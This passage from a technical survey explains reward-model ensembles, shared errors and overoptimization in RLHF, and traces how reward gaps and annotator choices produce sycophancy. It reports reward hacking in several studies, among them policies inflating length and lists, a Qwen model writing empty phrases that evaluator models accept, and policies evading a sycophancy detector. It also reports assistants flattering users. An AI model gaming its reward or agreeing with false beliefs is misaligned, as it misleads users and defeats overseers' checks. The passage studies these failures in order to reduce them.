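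With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance only to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Five models with independent errors would reduce it to 0.2. In general, $k$ correlated models reduce the variance as much as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, that number is about 1.7 for five models and approaches 2 as $k$ grows.

The table applies this to the earlier best-of-100 example, in which true quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of each model's error variance is now shared by all the models.

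| Reward models | Variance of the average error | True quality of the winner | Shared error in its score | Models' own errors in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 2.03 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |

Averaging the models' scores improves the answer that best-of-N picks, but it also slightly increases the shared error in that answer's score. Averaging reduces the noise from individual models, so best-of-N selects more strongly for both quality and the shared error. In this example the shared error is independent of quality, so it only inflates the score. If it favored bad answers, averaging would help best-of-N find them.

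### Five reward models from one base model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in a setup where a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, either with the original labels or with 25% of them flipped.

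The flips simulate disagreement between annotators, which the researchers put at 25% to 40% of pairs in earlier projects. If two annotators make mistakes independently, those disagreement rates correspond to individual error rates of about 15% to 28%, so a 25% flip rate is toward the high end.

Each ensemble had five proxy reward models that shared their training data and pretrained model. They differed only in the initial values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training data. The researchers combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization). The last two methods are pessimistic. Yan and colleagues later blended the worst-case score with a nominal reward.

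Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score. The second also ranks higher under the uncertainty-weighted rule if that rule subtracts half the variance from the mean, because the first answer's variance is 4 and its score drops to 0. But if all five models gave the first answer a 6, it would rank higher under every rule.

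The researchers tested best-of-N up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and none of the three ensemble rules led to overoptimization. With flipped labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean rule led to overoptimization.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

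The mean did worse partly because optimizing it moved the policy toward answers that some of the proxies scored too highly. With flipped labels, the variance between the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule.

The five proxies were trained on the same labels, so their disagreement came from initialization and data order. Much of the overoptimization in this setup therefore came from these arbitrary choices, as in the toy problem with 16 comparisons. Some overoptimization remained under PPO, which suggests that the proxies also shared errors.

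### Varying the pretraining seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, with a different random seed each time, which also changed the text the model saw. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations with an assistant, the reward models learned from human comparisons.

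The 25 models scored about the same on test comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models also rated an output more highly when the model that picked it had the same pretraining seed as they did, so they shared some of its errors. Agreement fell more as RLHF moved the policy further from its starting point, especially with a weak KL penalty.

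Averaging could therefore cancel more errors in an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. In best-of-N on summaries, outputs chosen by the mean of five such models beat the base policy's outputs 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seed varied and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen those comparisons, also preferred the ensembles' outputs to those of single models, and it detected more reward hacking under RLHF than the T5 judge.

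Some reward hacking persisted even when the reward models in the ensemble had varied pretraining. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, versus about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

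The shared data can explain the longer summaries. Annotators' preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, and every reward model extended this difference far beyond the lengths it had seen. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Only three of the five reward models raised the share of answers with lists to around half when used alone, but the ensemble did too, so an error can survive averaging even when only some of the models share it.

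The experiment can't separate reward error from annotator bias, because the labels came from people, who may prefer longer summaries. No human judged the final outputs, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. The design is still useful because it separates two sources of error that the stand-in experiment did not.

### The limit of many training runs

In a paper dated December 4, 2026, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a theoretical case for ensembles. They begin with an exact formula for how much KL-regularized training on a learned reward $r$ changes the average true reward:

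$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(r^*, w), \qquad w = \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by $w$, so the new average of the true reward $r^*$ is the base policy's average of $w\,r^*$. Since $w$ averages 1 under the base policy, subtracting the old average of $r^*$ leaves the covariance of $w$ and $r^*$. Training therefore lowers the average true reward exactly when this covariance is negative, meaning that the answers it makes more likely tend to be worse. With a trusted source of true rewards, developers could estimate the covariance from samples of the base policy before training.

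For ensembles, they treat each reward model as an independent draw from a distribution of training runs. Let $\bar r$ be the average score over all possible runs. The mean of $n$ reward models differs from $\bar r$ by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They prove that, if rewards are bounded, the true reward of a policy trained on this mean converges at the same rate to that of a policy trained on $\bar r$. If $\bar r$ equals the true reward, training on a large enough ensemble does as well as training on the true reward. If the runs share a bias, the trained policy converges to the one that the biased reward produces.

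The guarantee is weak under strong optimization. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant in their bound can be as large as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. This is a worst case, and they ran no experiments with ensembles.

$\bar r$ depends on what varies between runs. In the toy problem, averaging over random starting scores would even out the scores of the untested wrong answers but leave them above those of the tested wrong answers, because every run learns from the same 16 comparisons.

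Monteiro Paes and colleagues also blame the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say captures which answer people prefer but not by how much. That criticism holds only for an annotator who never errs, as the theorem on Bradley-Terry mistakes implies.

### Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

If reward models disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. It is tempting to conclude that an answer they agree on is safe. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why that doesn't follow. Write model $j$'s error as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ models and $u_j$ is its own, all independent of one another. Then

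$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and $c$ doesn't appear in it. They also prove that $c$ can't be recovered from the scores alone, because adding any function of the answers to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Measuring the shared error takes outside information or further assumptions.

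They then bound how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its true quality when best-of-N selects among $K$ answers. If the ensemble's average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected excess is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any error shared equally by every answer to the prompt. Averaging with $\rho = 0.5$ can at best halve $v$. The ensemble's bound for 10,000 answers is then the same as a single model's bound for 100, and it still grows with $K$.

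Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models and found that a panel of four, drawn from three model families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. When the panel chose among 32 answers, it overestimated the chosen answer's quality by 0.80 for one policy and 0.69 for another, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single model.

The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic, because the errors were measured against another reward model, whose mistakes look like an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose four models have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference model's errors also have variance 1. The four models' errors would then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, making the panel seem to be worth only 1.6 independent models. Afrin and Shihab derive this effect and propose using two independent references to remove it, but they validated the remedy only on simulated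 data.

A second experiment used school mathematics problems and checked each attempt against the correct answer. The policy was right in only about 3% of its attempts. Choosing the one of 32 attempts with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single models. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the mean.

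Models that write out verdicts also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models instead chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44.

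Some of this reflects questions on which people disagree. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two developers. Newer models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

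Training can lead a policy to exploit such shared weaknesses. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. The reward was the average log-probability with which four evaluator models answered "Yes" when asked whether the Qwen model's answer was correct. One evaluator was the model being trained, and the other three came from three other model families. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which most of the evaluators accepted.

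These evaluators had no training on comparisons for the task, so biased labels can't explain the weakness. Showing the evaluator the right answer on just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that dealing with shared error requires outside information.

### Correcting one shared bias

Averaging reward models does not remove the biases they share, so developers often correct these biases directly, for example by penalizing length or agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a correction can shift the optimization to a different bias.

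Suppose, for example, that length and confidence are normally distributed among the base policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. The reward model overrates both, with a weight of one point per standard deviation. At $\beta = 1$, training raises each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other's weight, which is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If developers remove the reward for length, length falls by half a standard deviation and confidence rises by a full one, so the policy exploits the error about confidence twice as much as before, even though that error hasn't changed.

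Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
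| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the harm. It is less clear how. A penalty this strong may cut useful content, which would lower accuracy without any optimization moving to confidence.

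They also prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the evaluation includes the true rewards. The result of training also depends on the base policy, and they construct four base policies that lead to different outcomes despite identical test results. Evaluating the trained policy while tracking the other suspect features can distinguish these outcomes. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to establish that the correction had succeeded.

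In one of their re-evaluations, a published method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But with one of those models, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

### Sources of shared error under unbiased annotators

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members differ in whatever caused it.

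| What differs between the reward models | Errors that averaging can shrink | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | Arbitrary scores for answers nobody compared | Those from pretraining, the comparisons or the annotators |
| Pretraining as well | Preferences inherited from one base model | Those from the comparisons, the annotators or habits common to all base models |
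| The comparisons as well | Accidents of one dataset | Those from features that accompany quality in every dataset, or from information all annotators lack |

The stand-in experiment supports the first row, and *Helping or Herding?* supports the second. Christian and colleagues found that the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for more than a quarter of the differences in how ten public reward models ranked single words. An ensemble built on one base model can't average that influence away. I know of no experiment here that isolates the third row. Doing so would require several independent sets of comparisons from the same ideal annotator.

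Even with an unbiased annotator, averaging reward models can leave an error that comes from the comparisons they were trained on. In the earlier example of confident answers, every reward model would learn to reward confidence, whatever its seed or base model, so averaging more of them would only estimate the same wrong score more precisely. Correcting the error takes more comparisons in which the confident answer is wrong.

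## How reward gaps become sycophancy

A reward model can overrate agreement with the user, just as it can overrate confidence. Researchers have looked for the source of sycophancy in annotators' comparisons, the reward models fitted to those comparisons, and the training that follows.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined whether that feedback was responsible.

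### What the comparisons reward

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the annotators' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

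Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of an answer winning, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. The effects were small, and with everything else equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The positive weight on agreement doesn't show that annotators like being agreed with, because annotators who care only about the truth could also produce it. The regression doesn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones, and it controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Users are often right, so when GPT-4 misjudges which answer is more truthful, the regression attributes part of the effect of truthfulness to agreement.

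*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated the two cases in three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

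| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases in which agreement is appropriate. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favored agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. If the language model judged those claims correctly, unbiased annotators can't have produced this preference. Annotators in Community Alignment, which samples from five countries to study diverse values, slightly favored correction on the same kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends partly on who the annotators are and what the project asks them to judge.

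### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It was trained on human comparisons for helpfulness, including some of those in the regression, and on a model's comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to answers from a version of Claude 1.3. They also measured sycophancy at several points during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and during the training of an older assistant with a different reward model.

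| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-N | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising text more when the user likes it | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Following the user's suggested answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

The same reward model lowered one form of sycophancy under best-of-N and raised it under reinforcement learning, so the reward model alone doesn't determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model scored produced a less sycophantic version of it. Best-of-N always gave more sycophantic answers with the ordinary version than with this one, even where both reduced sycophancy.

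In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time.

These figures come from a near-worst case. Each agreeing answer was the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096, while the corrections were not selected this way. The brief corrections also gave no reasons, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for detail.

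Crowd workers who saw the same explained corrections alongside answers that agreed with the user's misconception usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes look more like ignorance than a preference for flattery, as did those of the annotators who saw only a clean installation log.

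Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through every stage of training and tested them on three sycophancy benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

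This is good evidence that preferences aren't the only source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one in these models. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because all three developers used DPO or a similar method, which doesn't use a reward model. Other models also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models had been through preference training. That earlier training may have introduced some of the sycophancy they found.

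### From a reward gap to more agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain when optimization makes a sycophantic policy more sycophantic. They start from the last section's covariance formula, which holds for any feature of the answers and not only for the true reward. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the chances of agreement before and after training. Then $p' - p = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A, w)$, where $w$ is again the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. With only two kinds of answer, there is a simpler form. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. Training multiplies the total probability of the agreeing answers by $m_1$ and that of the correcting answers by $m_0$, then rescales so that the two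 sum to 1. The odds of agreement therefore change by the ratio of the averages:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose a base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correcting one. At $\beta = 0.5$, which is a tilt strength of 2 in Shapira and colleagues' notation, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.7$, from 0.43 to 1.16. The rate of agreement therefore rises from 30% to 54%. The table gives other cases with the same gap.

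| Base policy agrees | After training, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 98% |
| 70% | 79% | 86% | 99.7% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a confident base policy barely changes, because it produces few answers that agree with the user and could be amplified. Strong optimization removes this protection, as the first row shows.

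Under weak optimization, only the mean reward gap (the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones) matters. If the gap is positive, a little training increases agreement. Under stronger optimization, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. The mean gap is −0.5, which favors correction. With weaker optimization ($\beta = 5$), agreement falls from 30% to 29%. With stronger optimization ($\beta = 1$), it rises from 30% to 71% because training concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 5.

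For best-of-N, let $U$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, agreement changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a drawn answer that scores higher than a fraction $U$ of all answers has probability $U^{N-1}$ of beating the other $N-1$ draws. Suppose 30% of all answers agree with the user, but 60% of those in the top tenth by score do, and score is unrelated to agreement within the top tenth and within the rest. The selected answer then agrees with the user 38% of the time with best-of-4 and 56% with best-of-20.

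The formulas may explain why Sharma and colleagues' results differed between methods. The covariance depends on which answers the base policy gives and how the reward model scores them, so the same reward model can increase agreement for one policy or set of prompts and reduce it for another.

### When annotators' choices create a gap

Shapira and colleagues next ask which choices by annotators produce a positive gap. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$, both drawn from the base policy, they define the mixed-pair bias

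$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them exactly, each logarithm is the reward gap for that pair, so $B$ is the mean reward gap over the pairs.

A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive $B$. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Stronger training would still favor the better 90%, raising the odds of agreement by a factor of 1.35 at $\beta = 1$.

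Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the false belief stated in the prompt. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own prompts, because people are more likely to share beliefs stated in prompts they wrote. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and don't test it. The figures for invalid moral claims are weak evidence for it. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

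### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions where the user suggests a tentative wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

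So the reward usually favored correction, but on a large minority of prompts, training would push the other way. The count doesn't show how large the gaps were, and very small gaps could have either sign by chance. The two instructions also produced responses in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. Some of the prompts don't contain a false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

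They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The theory nearly guarantees this when the same reward model measures the gap and picks the answers. More usefully, a gap measured on answers written for that purpose also predicts what happens with a policy's ordinary answers. A version of that policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, though this is only one pair of models.

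Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five, and when the user suggested a wrong answer, each favored that answer more than 24% of the time, with the oldest doing so 63% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models could avoid annotators' biases, but model judges can favor sycophantic answers more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time and reward models did so at a similar rate, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a judge that rewarded values thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often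 than one trained with a judge told to play those values down.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. They look for the policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary trained policy.

The KL divergence between two policies is the sum of two parts. One depends on how often each policy agrees, and the other on how each divides its probability among the agreeing answers and among the correcting answers. The closest policy leaves those divisions as they are, which makes the second part zero, and lowers agreement only as far as the limit requires. Subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of all agreeing answers has exactly this effect, because it multiplies all their probabilities by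 the same factor. The odds of agreement become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}.$$

To bring them back to the base policy's odds, the last two factors must cancel, which gives

$$\lambda = \beta\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed. In the example, the penalty is $\lambda = 0.5 \times \log e = 0.5$, which equals the reward gap and brings the rate back from 54% to 30%. It doesn't reduce the 30% rate from before training, so it wouldn't fix the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

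This formula sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of compute at scale. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that keeps agreement from rising on average. They did not test either one experimentally, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

Both versions need a detector that can identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them. Endorsement is often implicit, for instance when an answer leaves out the obvious objection. Suppose the detector in the example misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, so that it catches agreement in 24% of the base policy's answers and misses it in 6%. With the penalty of 0.5, agreement still rises from 30% to 37% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 93% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all of the agreement is in forms that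 the detector misses, so the policy is now hacking the detector instead of the reward model.

It is also difficult to stop the reward itself from favoring agreement. *One Bias After Another* tried to do this by adjusting the reward model's internal representations. The adjustment couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm, because the representation of agreement overlapped with useful information.

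*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead uses a reward model that is a weighted sum of scores for named behaviors. The weights are fitted to choices that Google's Gemma made with Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. The paper therefore also fits a version in which undesirable behaviors can't have positive weights. This prevents the model from rewarding behavior scored as sycophantic, but it depends on those scores being accurate.

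### Whether unbiased annotators can produce a sycophantic reward

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to annotators' preferences rather than to a failure of reward modeling. Their theorem implies this in the idealized case, where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score. If the annotators are unbiased and the true reward favors correction on average, $B$ is negative, so the learned gap is negative too.

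Real reward models don't fit choices exactly, and Shapira and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\big|\,\text{mean gap} - B\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

The log-odds of a probability $q$ change at the rate $1/(q(1-q))$, which is at most $1/(\delta(1-\delta))$ in this range. An average error of $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities can therefore change the average log-odds by at most the right-hand side.

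They use only one side of the bound, to show that a strong enough bias in the annotators survives an imperfect fit. The other side allows a reward model to favor agreement even when the annotators don't. They state their theorem for a reward model fitted to unlimited data, but the proof uses only the fitted reward gaps, so it also covers errors from too few comparisons, poor coverage or training. Applying their result to unbiased annotators is an extension they don't make themselves.

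With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the gap can shift by up to $0.03/0.09 \approx 0.33$, enough to reverse a mild preference for correction. Suppose 49% of the agreeing answers are so good in other respects that they beat corrections 87% of the time, and the other 51% win only 10% of the time. The mean gap $B$ is then −0.19. A reward model that scores every agreeing answer about 0.3 points too high predicts win rates of 90% and 13%. Each prediction is off by only 3 percentage points, but $B$ rises to +0.11.

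The bound shows what can happen, but not how often it does. The example works because its probabilities are near 10% and 90%, where a small change in probability means a large change in reward. If agreement instead lost every comparison 45% to 55%, the predictions would have to be off by more than 5 percentage points to reverse the gap. At 20% to 80%, they would have to be off by more than 30.

To reverse the mean gap across many prompts, the reward model's errors must also consistently favor agreement, because independent errors in the scores of individual answers mostly cancel in the average.

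It could learn to do this because users are often right. Suppose users hold a true belief in 80% of the comparisons and a false one in 20%. The annotators are unbiased, and the better answer is always worth 2 points more, so they choose it 88% of the time. Now take a reward model that can tell whether an answer agrees with the user but not whether the user is right. It sees agreement win $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 \approx 73\%$ of the time, and the best-fitting gap is

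$$\log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

The reward model gives agreement one extra point on every prompt, including those where the true reward subtracts two. On prompts with a false belief, training on the reward model at $\beta = 0.5$ raises agreement from 30% to about 76%, whereas training on the true reward would reduce it to below 1%. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the fitted gap already matches how often agreement wins. Test accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the reward model would pick the annotator's choice in 73% of comparisons, close to the 75% that Yan and colleagues' reward models reached on real data.

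Real reward models recognize many false beliefs as false, so the effect should be strongest for the ones they can't recognize. This would explain why Claude 2's reward model did worst on the hardest misconceptions. However, the crowd workers also did worse on those, so mistaken labels could explain it too.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) deliberately linked agreement to correct answers by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. A reward model that used only this phrase would score an answer containing it $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ points higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn the same link from real comparisons with many valid claims.

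None of these experiments shows how much sycophancy arises in this way, because none fits a reward model to real conversations labeled by an annotator known to be unbiased. Researchers could do this with a stand-in annotator like Gao and colleagues'. They could have it judge only correctness, vary how often users are right, and measure the learned gap on prompts where the user states a false belief. If the explanation is correct, adding comparisons in which the user is wrong should shrink the gap, but averaging several reward models should not.

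### Working conditions as a shared bias

Annotators may also favor agreeable answers for reasons unrelated to the user's belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people who judge answers under prolonged stress may come to prefer immediate emotional support and validation. These annotators would then be biased, but they could still be sincere, and the bias might not show in any single label.

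Suppose 20% of judgments come from people under strain, and that the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer. Across all judgments, the probability of choosing that answer rises by 3 points. If it would otherwise have been 50%, the reward model learns an extra gap of 0.12 in favor of validation. KL-regularized training at $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the validating answer by about 3.3.

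Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift, even if they work independently. Correlation between annotators is a separate problem that makes their average less precise. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the paper calculates that the average is only about as precise as one from 48 independent annotators.

All these figures are illustrative, and the paper has no data from raters. Most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderators, who view violent or abusive material all day, and it isn't clear how similar their work is to comparing answers. The paper predicts that raters' preference for validating answers will be stronger the longer they have worked with distressing material. Only the companies that hold the annotation records can check this.

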